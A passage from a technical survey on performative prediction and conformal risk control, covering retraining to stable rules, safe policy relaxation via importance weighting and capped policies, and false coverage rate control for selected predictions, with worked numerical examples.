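Now suppose the bank forecasts a single default rate θ for its borrowers and charges more interest when the forecast is higher. Higher interest causes more defaults, and the true rate is 0.1 + 0.5θ, so L = 0.5. If the bank starts with a forecast of 0, 10% of its borrowers default. It raises the forecast to 10%, and 15% default. The next rate is 17.5%, and the rates approach 20%. A forecast of 20% is correct, so retraining no longer changes it. Such a rule is performatively stable, meaning it is optimal for the data its own deployment produces.

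A stable rule may not be the best one. With a forecast of 20%, the expected squared error per borrower is 0.16. With a forecast of 0, only 10% of borrowers default and the error is 0.10. The forecast of 0 is performatively optimal, meaning that no other forecast has a lower loss on the data it brings about, even though 0 is below the 10% default rate. The stable forecast has no ordinary regret, but its policy regret is 0.06 per borrower.

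Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges quickly to a stable rule if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and the population reacts weakly enough. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal rules lie close together. Without these conditions, a stable rule may not exist. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is at most 0.5 and 0 if it is higher, so retraining alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1 forever. Outcomes can jump like this when an institution acts on a cutoff, such as when a school gives extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below a certain level.

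Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid this problem by letting the institution choose at random among several models. They prove, without any assumption about how people react, that if an online algorithm has vanishing average regret, a random choice among the models it produced is approximately stable. In the example above, the institution could choose between forecasts of 0.5 and 0.501 with equal probability. Half the outcomes would then be 1, and no single forecast would do noticeably better on those data. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) develops another way to find such mixtures, designed to require few deployments.

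### Relaxing a rule in safe steps

A bank may care less about reaching a stable point than about staying below a loss limit on the way. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, designed a procedure for this. Their parameter increases with caution, so it is reversed here. Let λ be the highest predicted chance of serious late payment at which the bank approves an applicant automatically. The loss is 1 if the bank automatically approves someone who then falls seriously behind, and 0 otherwise. At λ = 0, staff review every application and the loss is zero by definition, which makes this the fallback. The procedure has five steps:

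1. Start at λ_0 = 0.
2. Deploy the current setting, λ_{t−1}, and collect data on n new applicants, who have reacted to it.
3. For each bolder setting λ, calculate the average loss A(λ) it would have had on these applicants.
4. Move to the largest λ for which A(λ) + c + τ(λ − λ_{t−1}) ≤ ε.
5. Repeat from step 2 if λ has risen by more than a minimum amount. Otherwise, stop.

The margin c comes from a tail bound, which limits how far a sample's average loss is likely to be from its expected value. The term τ(λ − λ_{t−1}) allows for how applicants may react to the next change.

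For example, let ε = 0.3, c = 0.035, τ = 1.4 and A(λ) = 0.5λ. The first step must satisfy 0.5λ + 0.035 + 1.4λ ≤ 0.3, so λ rises to 0.14. If applicants do not react, the next two settings are 0.24 and 0.32, and λ approaches 0.53. Without the correction for reactions, the bank would have moved to 0.53 in the first round.

The proof assumes that changing the deployed setting by some amount changes the expected loss of any fixed setting by at most γ times that amount. Unless the sample was unusually unrepresentative, the expected loss after a move is at most A(λ) + c + γ(λ − λ_{t−1}). This bound is at most ε if τ is at least γ. Li and colleagues divide the permitted chance of error, δ, among the rounds, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every deployed setting has an expected loss of at most ε and the final setting's loss is within a chosen tolerance of ε. This guarantee is stronger than a bound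 on the average loss over a run.

The guarantee depends on τ being large enough, and γ is usually unknown. Li and colleagues suggest using knowledge of the application to estimate the likely size of γ. A larger τ is safer but makes the steps smaller, so the procedure takes more rounds. The tolerance must also exceed 2c. If there is too little data to meet this condition, the procedure returns the fallback.

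Step 3 is difficult for a bank in practice, because it needs the repayment outcomes of applicants whom staff reviewed and may have refused.

Li and colleagues tested the procedure on a public credit dataset with simulated reactions. Applicants could lower their predicted risk by 0.3 if this was enough to get them approved. Only about 6% of people in the data fell seriously behind on payments, so the test used a subset with equal numbers of good and bad payers. The target loss was 0.3, the tolerance was 0.082, and each round used 2,000 applicants. Li and colleagues calculated that γ was at most 1.38. With τ at 1 or 2, almost every run ended with a loss between 0.218 and 0.3. The failure rate exceeded the permitted 10% only when τ was somewhere below 0.5, so the calculated limit on γ was probably much higher than this simulation required.

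A second test controlled the average of the worst 10% of losses on the unbalanced data. This needs a correction ten times as large relative to γ, because the whole effect of people's reactions might fall in the worst tenth. With 10,000 applicants per round and a target of 0.25, each run ended within its tolerance of 0.12.

### Coverage after the population settles

Mahrous and Di Pietro want prediction sets with the right coverage in the population that a stable rule produces. Their procedure retrains the rule until it is close to stable, deploys it, collects new data and calibrates the sets on them with split conformal prediction. If the deployed rule is a distance d from the stable one, coverage in that population is at least 1 − α − Ld, where α is the tolerated miss rate. For a 90% target with L = 0.5 and d = 0.04, coverage is at least 88%.

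Split conformal prediction gives at least 90% coverage in the population that supplied the calibration data. The definition of L implies that the probability of any event, including coverage of the true outcome, differs by at most Ld between that population and the stable one. Coverage in the stable population is therefore at least 90% minus Ld.

Mahrous and Di Pietro tested the approach on the same credit dataset, again with simulated reactions. Sets calibrated on old data fell well below 90% coverage as the reactions became stronger. Retraining and then calibrating on new data kept coverage close to 90% but widened the intervals.

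Finding the stable rule takes more data when people react strongly, because feedback magnifies estimation errors. In the interest-rate example, the true default rate is 0.1 + 0.5θ, so the stable rate is 0.1/(1 − 0.5) = 20%. A bank that estimates the 0.1 as 0.11 would expect a stable rate of 22%, turning an error of one percentage point into an error of two. With L = 0.9 in place of 0.5, the same error would grow to ten points. To be as accurate as it would be without feedback, the bank would then need an estimate ten times as precise, which takes 100 times as much data because precision improves with the square root of the sample size.

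Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that, in general, the data requirement grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − L)², and they give an algorithm that nearly matches this bound when the loss function is smooth and strongly curved. The algorithm reduces random error by averaging the models from the later rounds of retraining. For their more general algorithm, the data requirement grows as 1/(1 − L)³, so it is 1,000 times as large at L = 0.9 as at L = 0.

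They also measured how much data the first algorithm needed to keep the miss rate within two percentage points of its target. Their simulations covered values of L up to 0.7, and the results roughly followed the formula 107/(1 − L)² + 97:

| L | Increase predicted by 1/(1 − L)² | Sample size from the fitted formula | Increase in the fitted formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 204 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 525 | 2.6 |
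| 0.7 | 11 | 1,286 | 6.3 |

The measured increases are smaller than predicted because part of the data requirement does not depend on L. The fourfold and hundredfold figures therefore describe how the requirement grows and are not exact multipliers.

### Two worlds that the data cannot tell apart

When L is 1 or more, Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that no procedure with limited data can guarantee, in every environment, both coverage in the stable population and a set smaller than the full one. Their proof uses two environments, here two versions of the bank. The default rate is always a small amount s above the forecast in the first and s below it in the second. In both, the rate stays between s and 1 − s.

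Each round of retraining raises the forecast by s in the first world and lowers it by s in the second. The only stable forecasts are 1 − s in the first world, where almost everyone defaults, and s in the second, where almost nobody does. A useful prediction set must therefore contain only "default" in the first world and only "no default" in the second.

The proof makes s so small that the bank cannot tell from its data which world it is in. With 10,000 borrowers, s might be 0.00005, so at a forecast of 30%, the default rates in the two worlds are 30.005% and 29.995%. The sampling error is about half a percentage point, far larger than the difference between these rates. More data would reveal this difference, but for any sample size there is another pair of worlds with a smaller s.

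This is a worst-case result, and some strong reactions do not cause this difficulty. Suppose a higher forecast θ makes the bank choose its borrowers more carefully, so that the default rate is 0.2 − 1.5θ until it reaches zero. Here L = 1.5, and retraining moves away from the stable forecast: from 7%, it gives 9.5%, 5.75% and 11.4%. But a bank that knows the relationship is a straight line can try forecasts of 4% and 12%, observe default rates near 14% and 2%, and calculate that the forecast equals the default rate at 8%. The set containing only "no default" then has 92% coverage.

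The threshold of 1 also depends on how one measures the distance between rules. If the bank in the first example expressed credit scores on a scale from 0 to 100, its L would fall from 0.6 to 0.006, although its borrowers would behave the same. The ratio of the change in the retrained rule to the change in the old rule does not depend on the scale. In the interest-rate example, forecasts and default rates share a scale, so L is this ratio.

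If coverage only has to hold on average over many runs, a procedure can meet the requirement in both worlds by returning the empty set 10% of the time and the full set 90% of the time. The impossibility result must therefore concern the coverage of the set returned on each run. Mahrous and Di Pietro's lower bound on data needs has a related gap. It averages coverage over runs and requires a set smaller than the full one only with some fixed probability, so the same mixture is a counterexample when that probability is 10% or less. Their proof works if the procedure must return a smaller set every time.

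They recommend estimating L from pilot deployments and, if L is 1 or more, limiting how strongly predictions affect decisions instead of collecting more data.

### Why the long-run bound still holds

The long-run risk bound holds however the population reacts to the rule. A conformal controller for prediction sets would therefore keep its average miss rate near 10% in either of the two worlds above, without identifying which one it was in.

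This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the controller's task is easier in two ways. First, it only has to account for outcomes that have occurred. With s = 0.00005, even 10,000 rounds of perfect retraining would raise the forecast only from 30% to 80% in the first world. The controller could meet its bound throughout without observing the stable population, where almost everyone defaults. Second, it can return the full set whenever its recent miss rate has been too high, and Mahrous and Di Pietro's theorem excludes procedures that rely on this fallback.

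Dropping either requirement makes the problem easy. If full sets are acceptable, a bank can always return one. If the bank only needs coverage in its current population, it can calibrate on new data from that population, whatever the value of L. Performative Risk Control also sets no upper limit on γ, because it controls the loss of each setting it deploys and may stop at its fallback.

Farina and Perdomo's result is compatible with the impossibility result for a similar reason. In both worlds, any forecast between the two extremes is wrong by only s, so its expected squared error is within s² of the best possible on the data it produces. This makes the forecast almost stable, even if it is far from the exact stable point. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) links stability to multicalibration, which requires predicted probabilities to be right on average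 within many groups. As Mahrous and Di Pietro point out, accurate probabilities do not ensure useful prediction sets. A 50% forecast is perfectly calibrated if half the borrowers default, but a set with 90% coverage must still include both outcomes.

### When the world also changes by itself

A bank's borrowers also change for reasons unrelated to its forecasts, such as a recession. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, combine the two kinds of change in one model:

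D_t(θ) = (1 − w_t) D(θ) + w_t P_t.

Here D(θ) is the part of the population that reacts to the rule. P_t is a part that the rule doesn't affect but that may change over time, and w_t is the share of the data that comes from P_t.

People who do not react to a forecast can stabilize retraining. Suppose each extra percentage point in a lender's default forecast adds 1.2 points to the default rate among borrowers who react. If everyone reacts, each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable forecast by 1.2. If a quarter of borrowers don't react, the factor falls to 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.9, and retraining converges.

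But outside changes also move the stable forecast, and feedback magnifies their effect. In the same example, if the default rate among borrowers who do not react rises by one point, the overall rate at a given forecast rises by 0.25 points, but the stable forecast rises by 0.25/(1 − 0.9) = 2.5 points.

Lee and Zrnic compare retraining with each round's stable rule. They prove that retraining's total excess loss is at most a constant times the sum of its initial distance from the stable rule and the total distance the stable rule moves. Retraining therefore works well if outside conditions change slowly, but the bound is weak if they change sharply every round. They also give methods that follow the optimal rule as it moves. One deploys two slightly different rules at once, each to half the population, to estimate how people react. Its guarantee requires the expected loss, including the effect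 of people's reactions, to be convex in the rule.

Lee and Zrnic used credit data on 30,000 people to simulate applicants who changed some of their features to improve their scores. When the outside part of the population changed at random in every round, retraining did better if its share shrank quickly, but when that part stayed fixed, retraining did better if its share remained large.

Lee and Zrnic do not study coverage, but the argument behind Mahrous and Di Pietro's theorem also applies to outside changes. Suppose a bank calibrates its prediction sets for 90% coverage and keeps its rule fixed. If 5% of the population comes from the outside part and that part changes completely, the probability of any event changes by at most 5 percentage points, so coverage is still at least 85%. The bank can restore it to 90% by recalibrating on new data.

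## Can a new policy's risk be bounded before it acts?

An agent can bound a new policy's risk on average before using it, provided it knows how likely each policy is to take each action and has records from a policy that is already safe. A policy is a rule, possibly random, that maps what the agent observes to an action. A conformal controller, by contrast, learns that a setting is too risky only by using it and incurring losses. The old policy's records are useful because a new policy often takes the same kinds of action in different proportions. The agent can estimate the new policy's expected loss from these records by giving more weight to the actions the new policy favours. However, choosing a policy by these estimates makes them too optimistic.

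### Reweighting the records of a safe policy

Suppose a delivery robot picks one of three routes at random on each trip. It has made 1,000 trips under a safe policy, and its designers want it to use the shorter routes more often.

| Route | Probability, safe policy | Probability, new policy | Ratio | Losses recorded under the safe policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long way round | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1/3 | 9 in 900 trips |
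| Side path | 0.08 | 0.50 | 6.25 | 4 in 80 trips |
| Through the crowd | 0.02 | 0.20 | 10 | 10 in 20 trips |

The safe policy's average loss is 23/1,000, or 2.3%. The new policy takes the long way a third as often, so each of the 9 losses there counts as 1/3. It goes through the crowd ten times as often, so each of the 10 losses there counts as 10. The other 4 losses count as 6.25 each. The weighted total is 9 × 1/3 + 4 × 6.25 + 10 × 10 = 128, which puts the new policy's expected loss at 128/1,000, or 12.8%, although the robot has never used it.

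Statisticians call this importance weighting. If π_0 is the safe policy, π_1 the new one, X the context (such as the time of day) and A the action, then

E_{A∼π_1}[ℓ(X, A)] = E_{A∼π_0}[(π_1(A | X)/π_0(A | X)) × ℓ(X, A)].

The denominator cancels the safe policy's probability of taking the action, leaving the new policy's probability. The identity is exact for expected values, but an estimate from records can be noisy. In the example, 10 of the 12.8 percentage points come from only 20 trips through the crowd, so the standard error of that route's 50% loss rate is about 11 points.

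### How choosing a policy biases the estimate

If we estimate the expected loss of many candidate policies and deploy the boldest one that appears to meet the target, we may choose one that exceeds it. Even if each estimate is right on average, this procedure favors estimates that are too low. Suppose the target is 5% and there are 20 candidates, each with a true expected loss of 6%. If each estimate has a 10% chance of falling below 5%, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one candidate passes is 88%.

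Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, deal with this by arranging the candidates along a line from the safe policy to the new one and calibrating the choice itself. Their method has five steps:

1. Record the safe policy's losses. Use part of the data to train a new policy by any method, and keep the rest for calibration.
2. For a cap β, define a capped policy whose probabilities are proportional to min(π_1(a | x), βπ_0(a | x)). The cap limits how much more often than the safe policy it can take any action.
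3. Estimate the capped policy's expected loss by reweighting the calibration losses. Add one imaginary case for the next action, with the maximum loss of 1 and the largest weight that any action could have.
4. Start at the smallest β, where the capped policy is the same as the safe one, and raise β step by step. Stop before the estimate exceeds the target ε.
5. To act, draw an action from the new policy and accept it with probability min(1, βπ_0/π_1). If it is rejected, draw again.

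With a target of 5%, the search gives the following results for the robot. The true expected loss is calculated assuming the recorded loss rates are correct.

| Cap β | Long way | Side path | Crowd | True expected loss | Estimate with the imaginary case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (safe policy) | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| 1.2 | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 4.7% | 5.0% |
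| 2 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 6.2% | 6.6% |
| 10 (new policy) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 12.8% | 13.7% |

The search stops at a cap of about 1.2. The robot then accepts every draw of the long way, 19% of side-path draws and 12% of crowd-route draws. It accepts 42% of all draws, so it needs about 2.4 draws per trip. This procedure, called rejection sampling, also works for a language model, which has too many possible answers to add up all their capped probabilities. To change the target, a user can keep the same two policies and repeat only the search.

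### Stability in place of monotonicity

The proof for batch conformal risk control relies on a monotone loss, so it doesn't apply here. The loss from a given action doesn't depend on β, and the expected loss can fall as β rises. If only the side path were risky, with a 10% chance of a loss, the expected loss would rise from 0.8% under the safe policy to 5.4% at β = 6.25. It would then fall to 5.0% at β = 10 as trips shifted from the side path to the crowd route.

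Searching from the safe end helps because it requires every more cautious setting to pass as well. But Prinster and colleagues show that this is not enough. Their counterexample concerns ordinary losses that depend on a setting. It has three exchangeable cases, two known and one new, and here the target is 2/3:

| Setting | Loss of case 1 | Loss of case 2 | Loss of case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boldest | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
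| Bold | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Careful | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Safe | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a target of 2/3, the total loss across the three cases may be at most 3 × 2/3 = 2. The rule reserves 1 for the new case, so the two known cases may have a combined loss of at most 1. If case 1 is new, cases 2 and 3 stay within this limit at every setting, so the rule picks the boldest setting, where case 1 has a loss of 1. If case 2 is new, the rule picks the bold setting, where case 2 has a loss of 1. If case 3 is new, the rule picks the careful setting, where case 3 has a loss of 1. The expected loss is therefore 1, which is above the target of 2/3.

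The rule fails because its choice depends heavily on which case is missing. Any single setting that passes with all three cases has an average loss of at most 2/3, but the rule uses a different setting for each missing case. Prinster and colleagues therefore require stability, meaning that replacing one calibration case changes the chosen setting by at most s on average. If the loss changes by at most K per unit of the setting, the expected loss is at most ε + Ks. A user who knows K can lower the target to offset the Ks term.

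For policies, the bound becomes

expected loss ≤ ε + max(ε, 1 − ε) × s,

where s now limits the average relative change in β. With a target of 5% and s = 0.02, the limit is 6.9%. In the robot example, replacing one loss in the crowd with a harmless trip there would move the cap from 1.21 to 1.34, or 11%, but most replacements would hardly move it.

This version doesn't require an assumption about how smoothly the loss changes. If β changes by some factor, the capped policy's probability for any action changes by at most that factor. In the table above, doubling β from 1 to 2 raises the probability of the crowd route from 0.05 to 0.08. This bound is a property of the agent's own policy, so the agent can rely on it without knowing anything about the environment.

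### How stable are common losses?

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* uses a similar condition, but for adding a case instead of replacing one. Its rule chooses the least cautious setting that passes, even if a more cautious one fails, so it is never more cautious than the corresponding rule of Prinster and colleagues. How far the expected loss can exceed the target depends on the shape of the loss.

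The excess shrinks roughly like 1/√n if we assume only that the loss is between 0 and 1, the list of settings is finite, the data are independent and one setting always has zero loss. For 1,000 cases and 101 settings, the formula gives a bound of 7.5 percentage points on the excess, which is too much for a 5% target. The excess shrinks like 1/n if the loss changes smoothly with the setting and the average loss crosses the target steeply and doesn't come close to it again at bolder settings. If the average came close to the target at two distant settings, removing one case could make the choice jump from one to the other.

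The paper estimates the excess by resampling the calibration data, but this procedure has not been proven valid. For outlining polyps with a limit on the share of marked pixels that are wrong, the estimate was 0.00007, so no correction was needed. For an image classifier that answers only when it is confident enough, the estimate was 0.006 with 1,000 calibration images. Accuracy was slightly below the 90% target without the correction and slightly above it with the correction.

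The classifier's guarantee allows an excess of 0.006 over the target for a loss averaged over all images, including those it does not classify. If it classifies only half the images, its error rate on that half can exceed the target by 0.006/0.5 = 0.012. The paper's accuracy formula leaves out this division.

### When earlier results determine the next inputs

After the capped policy has acted for a while, the agent can train another policy on the results and calibrate again. The data then come from several policies, each depending on earlier data. Protein engineering has the same problem. A laboratory measures some proteins, fits a model to the results and makes the proteins that the model rates highest. The choice depends on the earlier measurements, including their errors, and tends to favour proteins that the model overrates.

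In 2022, Fannjiang and colleagues formalized feedback covariate shift, in which the distribution of new inputs depends on the earlier data, unlike in ordinary covariate shift. They extended conformal prediction to a single round of it, and Prinster and colleagues extended the method to many rounds in 2024. Both methods produce prediction sets for a policy that is already fixed. Using those sets to choose the policy would create a further dependence that the methods' guarantees don't cover.

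The multi-round method treats the recorded cases as a shuffled collection and weights each case by the probability that it came last, given the policies in use. Suppose the robot made one trip under the safe policy and then one under the new policy, and one trip went the long way while the other went through the crowd. The probability of the long way first and the crowd second is 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18. The probability of the reverse order is 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006. The trip through the crowd therefore came last with probability 0.18/0.186, or 97%. With feedback, the second policy may depend on the first trip, so the calculation for each order uses the policy that order would have produced.

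Twenty cases have about 2.4 × 10^18 possible orders, too many to enumerate, so *Conformal Policy Control* treats past data as independent draws from a mixture of the past policies. The weight is then the capped policy's probability divided by the mixture's. The method also estimates the largest possible weight from a sample of actions. These approximations make it practical, but the theorem covers only the exact weights.

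### Medical answers, measurements and molecules

Prinster and colleagues tested their rule for ordinary losses on about 4,850 medical questions. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers, GPT-4o split them into single claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo checked each claim against a reference answer. The rule sets a confidence threshold and removes claims below it. The loss is the share of the remaining claims that are false, and it can rise as the threshold becomes stricter. If an answer has one false claim and three true ones, and the model is most confident in the false one, a threshold strict enough to remove the three true claims raises the loss from 25% to 100%.

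The experiment set 20 targets for the average share of false claims, ranging from 0.5% to 10%. It used 25 random splits of the questions, each with 70% for calibration. The average share of false claims stayed at or below every target. The rule also kept at least as many true claims as two alternative methods, and often many more. One alternative replaces each answer's loss with the worst loss at that threshold or any stricter one. The other, Learn then Test, tests each setting statistically and bounds the loss with high probability instead of on average. The experiment tested only the threshold, since no policy changed, and its results depend on the accuracy of GPT-3.5-Turbo's checks.

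The second experiment did change the policy. A model chose which records to learn from in three datasets: 8,192 records on a robot arm, 1,503 on noise from aircraft wings and 33,005 on medical spending. It began with 48 records and added ten more, one at a time, favoring those with the most uncertain predictions. Prinster and colleagues marked unusual records as likely to violate a constraint and set a target violation rate of 20%. The capped policy met this target while the model's prediction error fell, in some cases below the error without a cap. The experiment's design may have contributed to these lower errors, because records that violated the constraint had noisier labels, so avoiding them gave the model cleaner data.

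In the biomolecular experiment, a small language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols. An artificial function that imitates protein design scored the sequences, and certain neighbouring symbols made a sequence infeasible. The safe policy learned from the history of a genetic algorithm that had started with one feasible sequence, and later policies learned from their own scored proposals. Without a cap, more than 80% of proposals were soon infeasible. The cap kept this share under control while the scores still improved.

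Targets that allowed more than 60% of proposals to fail gave the best scores, slightly outperforming the uncapped policy, probably because fewer trials were wasted. That failure rate is reasonable for computer trials that use few resources, but it is too high for a safety limit.

A fourth experiment compared the capped method with standard constrained Bayesian optimization on a two-dimensional artificial problem, with a 40% target for violations and three settings of how randomly the optimizer searched. At all three settings, the capped method kept violations well below the target, while the standard method exceeded it. The capped method also found solutions that were about as good or better.

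### From average risk to high probability

As with the batch rule, the bound on expected loss is an average over calibration sets, so an unlucky set can produce a policy whose expected loss exceeds the target. In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) aim to ensure that, in each round, the probability that the deployed policy's expected loss exceeds ε is at most δ.

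One method starts from a finite list of candidate policies and estimates each one's expected loss. It then adds a margin to each estimate that, with probability 1 − δ, covers the largest underestimate among all the candidates. Any candidate whose estimate plus margin is at most ε qualifies, and if none does, the agent uses the safe policy. Because the margin covers all the candidates together, the agent can choose any that qualifies, and the loss need not be monotone.

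To find the margin, the method multiplies each case's contribution to the estimation error by a random number from a standard normal distribution. It adds up the results for each candidate, records the largest total and repeats the process many times. With δ = 0.1, the margin is the value that 10% of these largest totals exceed. Resampling the records would not work because it would destroy the order in which they influenced one another.

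The guarantee holds only as the number of rounds goes to infinity. It also assumes that every action keeps some minimum probability and that the policies stabilize in a suitable way. It applies to each round separately, so with δ = 0.1 the risk could exceed its limit in two rounds out of 20 on average. The anytime-valid rule of Hultberg and colleagues covers all sample sizes at once, but it requires independent data.

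Guo and colleagues also replace the mixture approximation of the weights with one based on a table of the probability that each policy gave to each recorded action. They rescale the table's rows and columns in turn until each adds up to 1, and the last row then gives the weights. They report small errors in their tests, but the error can be large when there are few cases. For the two trips above, the rescaled table gives the trip through the crowd a weight of 85%, while the exact value is 97%.

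They prove that their estimator's variance has an upper bound no larger than that of ordinary importance weighting. This compares two bounds, not the variances themselves, and the difference between the bounds disappears as data accumulate. In the breast cancer test, however, the measured variance was lower too. Their four tests were:

| Task | Loss | Target ε | δ | Runs | Do past data change the policy? |
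|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer diagnosis | share of cancers missed | 0.04 | 0.1 | 500 | yes |
| Stock investment | chance of picking the worst option | 0.1 | 0.1 | 500 | yes |
| Safety questions for a language model | error rate among answered questions | 0.1 | 0.2 | 200 | no |
| Medical claims | share of retained claims that are false | several | 0.2 | 1,000 | no |

In the first three tasks, Guo and colleagues compared their method with an importance-weighted version of conformal risk control, rolling risk control and conformal policy control. The high-probability version had the lowest loss in all three and met the target as often as required. A version that controls only the expected loss stayed below the 4% target for breast cancer from the start, when it had 50 records, while the baselines needed more data. (A lower loss isn't an advantage in itself once a method meets its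 target, since a more cautious policy would also achieve it.)

For the medical claims, the new method again met its targets with the required probability. The rule of Prinster and colleagues kept more true claims but exceeded the target on too many splits, as expected, since its guarantee holds only on average. Learn then Test was reliable but much more conservative. The new method was designed for feedback covariate shift, and only the diagnosis and investment tasks tested it in that setting.

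### What the agent has to know in advance

All these methods assume that an action carries the same risk under the new policy as under the old one. If people react to the robot's more frequent trips through the crowd, the loss rate there might rise from 50% to 70%. At a cap of 1.2, the expected loss would be 5.9% instead of 4.7%, and no one could have learned this from the safe policy's records. The methods also assume that contexts keep coming from the same distribution. Prinster and colleagues suggest monitoring for changes and recalibrating when they occur.

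The agent has to know the probability of each action under every policy. A language model can calculate the probability of its own answer, but a doctor acting as the safe policy can't supply these probabilities. The agent can estimate them from data, but errors in the estimates weaken the guarantee.

The two policies also have to overlap. If the safe policy never takes an action, the cap is β × 0 = 0, so the capped policy never takes it either, however good the action is. Prinster and colleagues suggest mixing a little of the safe policy into the new one to make sure both cover the same actions. This adds no actions to the safe policy, so the robot still can't discover a route that the safe policy has always avoided.

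Finally, the bound is an average over contexts, so a policy that meets its target overall may still exceed it in some contexts, such as at night. Prinster and colleagues note that such a guarantee is suited to deciding whether to deploy a policy across a population, and is less informative about a particular action in a particular context. Unlike a long-run bound, it covers the first action under a new policy. But if the loss is an irreversible accident, a 5% target still allows a 5% chance of one on the first trip.

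## How is the error rate controlled among the predictions that are selected for use?

An average miss rate over all predictions does not limit the errors among the few that a user acts on. At a 10% miss rate, 100 of 1,000 prediction sets miss, and a user who selects 100 predictions could select exactly those 100. One remedy is to widen every set until the total number of misses is small compared with the number of selections. Another is to calibrate each selected prediction on past cases that would have passed the same selection. A third is to apply the conformal update only at the steps the user selects, which also works when the data are not exchangeable.

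### How selection concentrates errors

*Online Control of the False Coverage Rate and False Sign Rate* (Weinstein and Ramdas, 2019) describes a company that tests a new drug every week. Each trial gives an estimate of the drug's effect, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. The 99% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 2.58, and the company reports it only if the estimate is above 3. If none of the drugs works, 99% of all the intervals, reported or not, contain the true effect of zero, but every reported interval misses it because it lies above 0.4.

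Prediction sets have the same problem. *Online selective conformal inference* (Humbert, Gazin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a classifier chooses between two labels and the user wants only definite answers, meaning sets with a single label. A set with both labels can't miss the true label, so if 10% of all sets miss it, 40% contain a single label and none are empty, a quarter of the definite answers are wrong.

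### Three ways to count the errors

Let S_t be 1 if the user selects prediction t and 0 otherwise, and let err_t be 1 if its set misses the truth. The false coverage proportion (FCP) after T steps is the share of selected predictions that miss:

FCP(T) = Σ S_t err_t / max(1, Σ S_t).

The false coverage rate (FCR) is the expected value of the false coverage proportion (FCP). Selection-conditional coverage requires that, at each step t, the prediction set miss the true outcome with probability at most α, given that the user selects prediction t.

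The FCR can be low even when some of the selected predictions miss often. Suppose a user selects every prediction, half of them made in the daytime and half at night. If the daytime predictions never miss and the night-time ones miss 20% of the time, the FCR is 10%, but the night-time predictions have only 80% coverage, not 90%.

Selection-conditional coverage doesn't guarantee a low FCR either. Suppose a user always acts on a first prediction, and acts on a second only if the first was right. Each has a 10% chance of missing when the user acts on it. With probability 0.1, the first misses and the FCP is 1. Otherwise the user acts on both, and the FCP averages 0.05. The FCR is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 14.5%. It exceeds 10% because a miss on the first prediction leaves only one selection, so the FCP is 1 instead of 1/2. The modified FCR, which divides the expected number of misses by the expected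 number of selections, is 0.19/1.9 = 10% here.

Weinstein and Ramdas prove that conditional coverage does control the FCR if it also holds given the earlier selection decisions and the selection rule is decision-driven, meaning that it depends on the past only through those decisions. The user in the example breaks the second condition because their selection rule depends on whether the first prediction was right.

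A run without selections also counts as error-free in the FCR. If no drug works, the company above has about a 7% chance of reporting anything in a year, so its FCR for the year is about 7% even though every report is wrong. The positive FCR, which averages only over runs with at least one selection, is 100%.

### Spending error levels

Weinstein and Ramdas's method, LORD-CI, gives each step an error level α_t before the data for that step arrive. An interval at that step must miss with probability at most α_t, ignoring selection. At every T, the levels must satisfy

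α_1 + … + α_T ≤ α × max(1, number of selections up to T).

The sum includes steps at which the user selects nothing. With 1,000 predictions, 100 selections and α = 0.1, the levels may add up to 10, an average of 1% each. The expected number of misses among all 1,000 predictions is then about 10, so even if all the misses are among the 100 selected predictions, only about 10% of those are wrong.

One way to stay within the limit is to start with a budget W_0, add α − W_0 at the first selection and add α at each later selection. The method spreads each amount over the following steps in fixed proportions that sum to 1. The table uses α = 0.1, W_0 = 0.05 and proportions of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The last column gives the margin on either side of an estimate whose error is normal with standard deviation 1.

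| Step | Level α_t | Selected? | Sum of levels | Limit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | no | 0.025 | 0.1 | 2.24 |
| 2 | 0.013 | yes | 0.038 | 0.1 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 0.031 | yes | 0.069 | 0.2 | 2.15 |
| 4 | 0.066 | no | 0.134 | 0.2 | 1.84 |
| 5 | 0.033 | no | 0.167 | 0.2 | 2.13 |
| 6 | 0.016 | no | 0.184 | 0.2 | 2.40 |

At step 4, the level consists of 0.003 from the starting budget, 0.0125 from the first selection and 0.05 from the second. If the user selects nothing more, the sum of the levels over all steps approaches 0.2 and the margins keep growing, whereas an ordinary 90% interval would have a margin of 1.64 throughout. The drug company would benefit from this because once its level is below 0.27%, the margin is more than 3, and the interval around an estimate just above 3 no longer excludes zero.

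These levels keep the modified FCR at or below α for any decision-driven rule. The proof for the FCR itself also requires that an extra earlier selection never prevents a later one.

Because the levels don't depend on selection, the user can look at an interval before deciding whether to report it, and could, for example, report only intervals that exclude zero. Intervals calibrated for conditional coverage can't ensure that the reported intervals exclude zero. The company could calculate the distribution of an estimate given that it is above 3, but the resulting interval might still contain zero. That distribution can also be too complicated to calculate.

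Conformal prediction can supply the intervals for LORD-CI, but the known proof uses only calibration data from before the run and assumes that the selections don't depend on that data. Selecting by the conformal interval would break that assumption. Low error levels also require many calibration cases, and at step 2 above, a finite interval needs at least 79.

### Calibrating on cases that would also have been selected

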